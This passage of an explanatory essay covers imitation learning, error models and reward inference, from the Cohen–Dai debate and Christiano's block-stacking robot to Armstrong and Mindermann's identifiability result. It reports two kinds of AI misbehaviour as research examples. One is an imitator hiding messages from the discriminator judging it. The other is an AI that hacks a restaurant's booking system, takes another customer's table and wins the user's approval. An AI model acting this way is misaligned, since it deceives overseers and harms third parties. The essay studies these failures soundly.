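Taylor was also unsure how safe selective scoring would be, because a system that does a task differently from a person may do it dangerously. She hoped that a crude model of the person would at least avoid edge instantiation, in which a system meets its stated goal through an extreme case that nobody intended. She wanted to see whether the version that infers people's aims could behave dangerously in a realistic setting. The dose example shows that matching a mean and variance is not enough when the danger lies in rare outputs, but a designer who knew of the danger could easily add a maximum dose. Unknown dangers are harder to handle, because the designer has to choose which features to match before seeing what goes wrong.

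A full log-loss score can also be hard to use, because predicting random behaviour can take much more computation than imitating it. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* notes that a system that can efficiently imitate a person may not be able to efficiently compute good probabilities for what the person does. For example, an imitator can run a pseudorandom generator as easily as a person can, but it cannot efficiently predict the person's output without the person's seed.

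Training can avoid this problem by using a second system to distinguish imitations from real human output. The imitator then gets a good score whenever it can produce human-like output efficiently. But this method is also selective, because the imitator learns to match only the features that the second system can detect. Arbital's example is an imitator that produces photographs of cat drawings, as people do, but hides messages in them that the second system cannot find.

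### Must an imitator learn every quirk?

In 2019, two AI safety researchers debated whether imitating people wastes resources on irrelevant detail. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen had proposed recording a group of people working at a computer and training a system to act as they would. Many fast copies of this system might be able to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Wei Dai doubted that a system trained to predict people's actions could be ready in time. He argued that an AI pursuing a goal can choose how closely to model people. It needs an accurate model of someone's strategic thinking to compete with them, but it can ignore how a particular image brings back a memory that affects an unrelated decision. Dai saw no obvious way for a system trained to predict people's actions to concentrate on their values and strategic reasoning instead of on error tendencies caused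 by quirks of physiology and psychology. As evidence, he pointed out that programs tend to reach human-level play in multiplayer video games before anyone can build a program that plays like a human.

Cohen replied that an imitator only has to model people in situations they will face. An AI choosing among plans also has to model how people would respond to plans it never carries out, as well as much of the rest of the world. He objected to the evidence from games because game-playing programs usually model their opponents as playing much as they do, which takes almost no extra work.

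He also expected an imitator to learn human quirks last. The task and a human way of doing it largely determine what a person does, so he thought a moderately accurate imitator would get those right and quirks would make up most of its remaining error. He considered this error safe to ignore. A dangerous AI would also have to learn any bias that everyone shares and that is impossible to miss in routine work, and he thought such biases would follow fairly naturally from modelling people as planners who take obvious shortcuts. He granted that Dai's effect was probably real but thought it was small.

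In the typist's case, random quirks waste little capacity, because once a predictor has learned their rate and common forms, further training on them brings almost no gain on new text. Systematic quirks are a bigger problem. A person's favourite phrases and habitual misspellings may appear on every page, so learning them reduces log loss. A decision about whether to obey a dangerous order may come up once in a career and add only a few bits to the total. Training to reduce log loss would then favour learning the misspellings, though only the decision matters for safety. Cohen's expectation that quirks will be learned last is therefore plausible for behaviour that the task largely determines, but it may not hold for rare and important choices.

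Selective scoring is one answer to Dai's question, and Dai had linked to Taylor's proposal earlier in the discussion. Cohen called its ideas interesting but said they concerned how to approximate ideal prediction with realistic computing power, a problem he was setting aside. Dai considered that problem central because a safe but slow method might arrive after a dangerous one. Cohen's later work with Marcus Hutter is mainly about safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they examine six arguments that a system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each is mistaken. Even if they are right, Dai's objection about computing power still needs an answer.

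### When the detail is worth its cost

The rule for adding detail depends on how much a bit is worth, and log loss weights every bit equally. In practice, some errors cost far more than others. Suppose one prescription in 10,000 has a misplaced decimal point, and each such error causes $100,000 of harm, an average of $10 per prescription. If a second pharmacist can catch every error for $5 per prescription, checking all of them halves the total cost.

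Now suppose a predictor can pick out the tenth of prescriptions that contains 80 per cent of these errors. Checking only those costs an average of $0.50 per prescription and leaves $2 of harm, a total of $2.50. The extra detail halves the cost again but reduces log loss by only about 0.0002 bits per prescription, so a developer who judged it by log loss would probably discard it. Mindermann and colleagues' method could lead to the same mistake, since it is designed to give low priority to unusual examples that contribute little to average loss. The developer can correct for this by weighting each error by the harm it causes.

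Detail can also be valuable when many people err for the same reason. Suppose each person's error has variance σ² and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error of n people is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated, the average error of 100 people has a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1, that figure rises to 3.3, and even with a million people it would be about 3.2. A predictor that has learned only the rate and spread of individual errors cannot distinguish correlated errors from uncorrelated ones, because each person's errors look the same in both cases.

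If an office's typists together type 10,000 words an hour and independently mistype 2 per cent of them, they make 200 errors an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 14. If instead the heating fails half the time, and everyone mistypes 3 per cent of words in cold hours and 1 per cent in warm ones, the average is still 200, but the standard deviation is about 101. Knowing whether the office is cold reduces it to about 14 again. The same information saved only 0.004 bits per word when it concerned one typist's tiredness. It is worth much more to someone deciding how many proofreaders to hire for the hour, who can get it from a cheap thermometer.

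*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* shows that averaging the predictions of several models removes only the part of the loss that comes from their disagreement. Three models with 9.7 billion parameters have an average loss of 0.644 bits per byte, and combining them lowers it to 0.628. That is still about 0.17 above the central estimate of the floor, because the models mostly share the remaining errors. Agreement between predictors is therefore not good evidence that their remaining errors are random.

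In a contest, a small regularity in a player's choices can be worth more than its effect on log loss suggests. Suppose two players bet a dollar on each round of a guessing game, and one of them chooses heads with probability ½ + δ. An opponent who knows this can win an average of 2δ dollars per round by always guessing heads. But predicting heads with probability ½ + δ instead of ½ reduces log loss by only about 2δ²/ln 2 bits per round, which shrinks much faster as δ gets smaller.

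| Chance of heads | Log loss saved per round | Opponent's expected profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 20 cents |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | 10 cents |
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 2 cents |

Over 10,000 rounds, even the smallest of these biases gives the opponent an expected profit of $200. But detecting a bias that small takes thousands of rounds, and the player may change her habits once she starts losing. The opponent should consider that risk when deciding whether the data is worth collecting.

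People can also take advantage of a predictor that allows for random errors. If a tax office excuses honest slips, some taxpayers will disguise false claims as slips. The office can't check every figure, but it can record whom each error it finds favours. If slips were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of 30 or more out of 40 favouring the taxpayer would be about 1 in 900. Such a record would justify a closer look but not prove fraud, because some honest mistakes, such as forgetting small payments received, also tend to favour the taxpayer. To tell the difference, the office would need to know how often honest people make each kind of mistake.

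## Copying people and inferring their aims when the error model is wrong

A system that can predict what a person will do can act on that person's behalf. It can copy the predicted action, or infer what the person wants and look for a better way to get it. Inferring aims requires an *error model*, which describes how the person's behaviour departs from those aims. Copying may need one too, because a machine that can't copy perfectly has to match some parts of the behaviour at the expense of others.

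### A robot that copies the failures

Copying appeals to some safety researchers because a system that only does what its user would do won't try to take over the world unless its user would. The user doesn't have to be good at the task, since the system could copy a person who has help from another AI. Paul Christiano describes these advantages in Arbital's *Against mimicry* but considers the approach seriously flawed. Most machines won't be able to match people exactly, and the closest match may be useless.

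In his example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. She stacks them in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does. Since she never takes ten seconds, the robot matches her most often by failing every time.

The result hardly changes if she very occasionally stacks slowly. Suppose she does so once in 10,000 trials, and let f be the probability that the robot fails. The KL divergence from the robot's behaviour to hers is

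f log₂(f/0.05) + (1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/0.0001)

This is lowest when the robot fails and stacks slowly in the same ratio as she does, so f = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0001), or 99.8 per cent.

| Robot's behaviour | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 13.3 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 12.6 |
| Stacks slowly 0.2% of the time, fails 99.8% | 4.3 |
| Always fails | 4.3 |

Log loss uses the divergence in the other direction, from her behaviour to the robot's. This divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never stacks quickly. If the designer leaves out her quick successes, the failure rate that minimises log loss is again 99.8 per cent.

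Christiano adds that a robot that always fails is the hardest to tell apart from the person, but this depends on how the judge is scored. Suppose the person fails 5 per cent of the time and never stacks slowly, and a judge sees one trial and guesses who produced it. The best judge is right 97.5 per cent of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails only 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. If the judge has to give probabilities instead, the robot that always fails is harder to identify, because the judge's expected log loss is 0.145 bits against it and only 0.05 bits against the robot that usually succeeds.

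A designer could use selective scoring, described earlier, to make the robot ignore speed. But the designer would first have to know that success matters and speed doesn't, which is a judgment about the person's aims. Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise something, such as an inferred aim or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

### Meeting halfway

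Christiano also proposed that the person should make the task easier to copy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a game with a human called Hugh, an AI called Arthur and a second AI called Eva. Eva looks at each result and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur produced it. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but only in ways that still complete the task.

In the block-stacking example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur could then match him by stacking slowly, and a failure would identify Arthur because Hugh never fails. Neither AI tries to achieve any result outside the game, so Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, she can treat them as a sign of Arthur. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid them.

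The method can only teach Arthur tasks that he and Hugh can both do in ways Eva can't tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the method can't teach Arthur to move, even though both can move. Hugh also has to understand what Eva looks for, so she needs to give detailed feedback, explain her judgments or have a design he can inspect. To teach Arthur anything beyond these shared abilities, developers would need a further process in which earlier systems help train later ones. Christiano was unsure how often that would work.

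### Choosing the likeliest action

A robot that imitates a person would copy her slips even if it had all her abilities. It can avoid this by taking the action she is most likely to take, instead of drawing one at random from the predicted probabilities. This removes random errors but can make systematic ones more frequent.

In the earlier example, a person answers 100 questions and gives her favoured answer 88.7 per cent of the time. Her favoured answer is right on 80 questions and wrong on 20.

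| | Errors on the 80 questions | Errors on the 20 questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own answers | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| A copy that draws from her probabilities | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| A copy that always gives her likeliest answer | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last copy makes fewer errors overall, but it gets all 20 of the other questions wrong, whereas she occasionally gets one right. Similarly, a copy of the writer who misspells "definitely" three times in four would misspell it every time.

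A model trained on many people also loses some of their systematic errors if it always chooses the most likely action, because it keeps an error only when that error is the most common response. If one writer in four always types "definately" and the rest spell the word correctly, the model will spell it correctly.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can use this vote to outperform everyone it learned from. They consider several experts who answer the same questions and a model that learns the average of their probabilities perfectly. If the model draws its answers from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. It can beat the best expert only by shifting probability towards the most likely answers. Developers do this by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls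 how random the output is. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate experts beats the best of them at a low enough temperature exactly when it would do so by always giving its most likely answer. This happens when a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random, or when several experts are each right in their own field and guess outside it. Suppose there are two such experts, with ten possible answers to each question and equal numbers of questions from the two fields. Each expert is right 55 per cent of the time. When their probabilities are averaged, the right answer to every question has 55 per cent and each wrong answer has 5 per cent, so a model that always gives the most likely answer is never wrong.

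The researchers tested the idea on chess by training small transformers on online games written as plain text. They did not give the models the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. When sampled at a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training games. The third did not play above 1500.

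For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from an average position by only about 2 percentage points, from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent. The gain was much larger in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. The model also played the engine's top move 30 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

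Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not like a noisy player rated 2000. They found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which fits this explanation. But they could measure variety only in positions that came up many times, mostly in openings and endgames, and a comparison of three models can't show much about its cause. Variety is also only a rough guide to whether players share errors. Players at the same level share some blunders, as Maia's predictions showed, and a model that always plays the most likely move would repeat them.

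These results modestly support Yudkowsky's view that learning from people does not limit a model to human ability. Zhang and colleagues say they found only that errors were removed, with no evidence of new abstract reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that low temperature helps as long as the errors are uncorrelated. It adds that a model can also outperform its sources by learning each skill from the people who are good at it, if people mostly write about what they know, or by combining knowledge from different experts, if its training data are varied enough. The experiments used controlled settings, and the framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

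### Deciding what counts as a mistake

To correct an error that most people share, a system needs an estimate of what they were trying to do. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes a person's behaviour and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person wants it. The program can then look for better ways to get the outcomes the person wants.

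Christiano argued in 2015 that inferring what a person wants from their behaviour is hard even with perfect information. He imagined having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power, and asked how to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A more accurate model of the person doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect model would only reproduce the table, which is enough to imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, a system has to discard some parts of the behaviour, and it can identify those parts only with an error model.

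Designers therefore can't leave the error model until the end. Christiano thought simple error models, such as random noise with a bias towards better actions, were good enough for a task like driving across town but probably not for designing a city. He expected a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

The man described earlier sets out for lunch at a café and always stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Several explanations fit his behaviour.

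| How he chooses | What he wants |
|---|---|
| Overvalues whatever is close | Lunch more than a doughnut |
| Picks what he likes best | A doughnut more than lunch |
| Picks what he likes least | Anything more than a doughnut |
| Follows a habit, whatever he wants | Impossible to tell |

All four explanations predict that he will stop at the shop tomorrow. A system that accepts the first would suggest a route that avoids the shop, and one that accepts the second would bring him a doughnut at home. Further observation could help distinguish these two, since he might choose the café if someone asked him before he left. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to determine which explanation is right.

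### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person further would add no information.

If the planner, the process that turns a person's aims into choices, could be anything, then any reward function R fits the person's observed behaviour π, because some planner ignores R and always produces π. An earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is some possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

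Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that describes something. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces π.
- The person wants only to do whatever π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
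- The person wants only to avoid what π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Anyone who has π can write each of these with a few extra instructions. Anyone who has a sensible pair (p, R) can also compute π from it, by applying p to R. So, for small constants a and b,

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + a ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

The absurd explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits.

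A similar argument applies to the opposite of what the person wants. If we reverse every reward and use a planner that reverses the rewards again before following p, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The description is only slightly longer or shorter, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish someone who pursues an aim competently from someone who pursues its exact opposite and always gets it wrong.

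The proof holds only up to a constant, which leaves some room for disagreement. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, and the reversed version takes ten extra bits, the sensible version is about 1,000 times as likely. But that advantage comes from the programming language rather than from evidence about the person, and a language built around minimising rewards could favour the reversed version.

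Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a sensible explanation has to account for the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The conjecture is plausible, but the proof about reversed rewards doesn't depend on it.

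They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

*Goal completion* illustrates one such assumption with a pilot docking a rocket at a space station. The engine sometimes delivers less thrust than the pilot asks for, so she should start braking early, but she accelerates instead. If she pressed the wrong control, she should try to undo the mistake on the next turn. If she is overconfident and planned as though the engine always worked, she will follow the plan and make desperate corrections near the end. Or she may not want to dock at all. Her next actions are good evidence about which explanation is right only if we assume that she is fairly competent and that people try to repair their slips.

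### Learning the error model

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a system might learn them from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain why assuming a particular bias in advance is risky. For example, a student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, then work through the last nights and still miss the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A program that assumes people overvalue the near future might instead conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that she can write it again.

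Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around a grid with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or too attracted to rewards close by. The researchers simulated each type with and without random errors. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then worked backwards through it to find the rewards that would explain the behaviour. They scored the inferred rewards by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn using them.

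| Error model | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67% |
| Network that assumes softmax noise | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and learns both planner and rewards | 86% |
| The same network without that starting point | 3% |
| Exact planning formula with no learned biases | 72% |

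Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead us to expect the 3 per cent result. Given neither known rewards nor an assumption that people plan well, the network found rewards that explained the behaviour but were almost useless. Starting from perfect planning was enough of a normative assumption to fix this.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the benefit of learning, because the network was only an approximate planner. For simulated people who planned perfectly, the exact formula reached 98 per cent and the learning methods only about 87. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the gain from learning biases. That seems too pessimistic for a group with many kinds of error, since the exact formula averaged only 72 per cent across all the simulated people, well below both successful learning methods. The lack of real participants is a stronger reason for caution. The method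 also assumes that a person has the same biases in every task, which may not be true.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn a direct mapping from what people do to what they want, without a model of behaviour. Someone must still specify what people wanted in the training tasks, so the labels now contain the normative assumption.

### When irrational behaviour is informative

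A person's errors can also make their aims easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver in traffic. A driver who plans well behaves the same way whether or not she likes to go fast. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake to make immediate progress, while one who doesn't stays in her lane. An observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore infer from her behavior whether she likes speed.

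The man with the doughnuts can provide the same kind of evidence if he knows his weakness. Suppose lunch is worth 10 to him and he takes the slightly longer route that avoids the shop. A man who never changed his mind on the way would have no reason to take it. With the discounting formula used earlier, he would take the longer route only if a doughnut were worth between about 3.3 and 6.2. If it were worth less, he could walk past the shop without buying one, and if it were worth more, he would plan to eat one.

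Random errors are informative too. Under softmax, a person errs less often as the gap in value between two options grows, so her error rate shows how strongly she prefers the better one. If she never erred, her choices would show which option she prefers but not by how much.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. They measured the log loss on the true reward function after an observer with the correct error model had watched 3, 15 or 30 steps. With 30 steps, every kind except one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that allowed better inference than perfect rationality. A form of optimism produced the largest improvement. These comparisons use the best setting for each kind, so they do not show that irrationality usually helps.

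With the wrong error model, the observer can be worse off than if it had learned nothing. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether the man prefers lunch or doughnuts, and assumes softmax with a gap of 1 unit. Each stop at the shop multiplies the odds in favour of doughnuts by 2.7, so after ten stops they are about 22,000 to one. If he really prefers lunch, the observer's log loss is 14.4 bits, compared with 1 bit if it had ignored his choices. More data increases the loss, because the observer counts each repeat of the same systematic error as new evidence.

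Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that treating a systematically irrational person as noisily rational could be worse for an observer than keeping its original beliefs. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. A model of someone's biases therefore doesn't have to be exact to be useful, although the tests used only simulated people.

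### How much harm a small modelling error does

No error model will be exact, and even a nearly correct one can lead to badly wrong conclusions about a person's aims. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed error model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like but whose aims are far from the inferred ones.

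The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. In one example, a person with certain aims gives a billion times the weight the model predicts to actions in a tiny interval around the recorded one. If the interval is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, but the recorded action is very strong evidence of aims that are unlikely under the model. Hong and colleagues think such people are improbable in practice.

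They also prove a more reassuring result. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the person's true rewards and θ̃ the numbers that the system infers. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence measures, in nats, how far the error model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the rewards. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, so the typical distance is at most 0.28. Because the error is squared, a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the typical distance.

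The bound requires that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again as the parameter rises further. Some ordinary models break this rule. In the earlier example of risk aversion under softmax, the predicted rate of taking the gamble first fell and then rose as risk aversion increased. A rate of 27 per cent fits both a person who doesn't mind risk and one with a risk aversion of about 0.37, so a small error in the model could lead to a large error in inferring a person's attitude to risk.

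The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For people who undervalue the future, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence with a formula that depends on the number of actions, the largest reward and two discount factors, which set how much each step of delay reduces a reward's value. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 in the model and 0.9 in the person, the bound is 900 nats. The true divergence might be small, but this bound is too high to guarantee that.

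Their experiments are more encouraging than that figure. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft, inferred rewards improved steadily as the error model got closer to the simulated person's behaviour. The researchers also recorded ten real players, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, and combined the recordings into one model of human play. As they moved the assumed model step by step towards this combined model, the inferred landing site became more accurate, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake. But the system had to infer only one number, and the researchers assumed from the start that the true reward was identifiable, which leaves out the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

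*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies one modelling error that does little harm. If a person's choices follow softmax and the system assumes the wrong consistency, it infers the right rewards multiplied by a constant. Suppose one outcome is better than another by 1 unit and the person's consistency is 3. A system that assumes a consistency of 1 will infer a gap of 3 units, but it will still rank the outcomes correctly.

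The constant matters when the system weighs the reward against something else. If helping loses 2 units of reward, this system will still help for a benefit that is really worth only 1. Misjudging people's consistency by the same amount on every question does less harm than misjudging it by different amounts, as happened when complicated gambles made people seem more averse to risk than they were. The same paper finds that when people are slightly mistaken about the goal, the inferred reward carries over to new settings about as well as their own behaviour does. Its method does not apply to perfectly consistent people, because it relies on random errors to identify the reward.

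New situations remain difficult even when the error model is right. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a person who always acts optimally in one setting and a system that has to act for her in another. If the designer sets no limit on the size of rewards, every policy the system might follow has an infinitely bad worst case among the rewards that fit her past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar problem for AI agents. It calculates bounds on what an agent might do when its surroundings change, given its past behaviour and uncertainty about how the agent represents the world.

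### Errors in human ratings

The same problem arises when developers train AI systems on people's ratings instead of their actions. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on another customer's reservation. The user sees only a confirmed booking and gives it a thumbs up.

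If raters sometimes press the wrong button, developers can collect more ratings until the slips average out. Averaging removes independent errors but not shared ones, as with the majority vote in chess. In the restaurant example, every rater who sees only the confirmation will approve, so more ratings won't help. A system trained on the assumption that raters make only random errors would learn that taking someone else's table is what people want.

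Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, no longer worries much that a model won't know what people want. A language model can tell that "clean up the room" does not mean knocking down a house of cards. She worries that developers train the model towards a reward learned from ratings instead of towards this knowledge. She thinks asking the model directly what people would want is promising, but found the models of 2024 unreliable. When she asked for an answer with an explanation, one model rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it approved the same plan when she asked only for yes or no.
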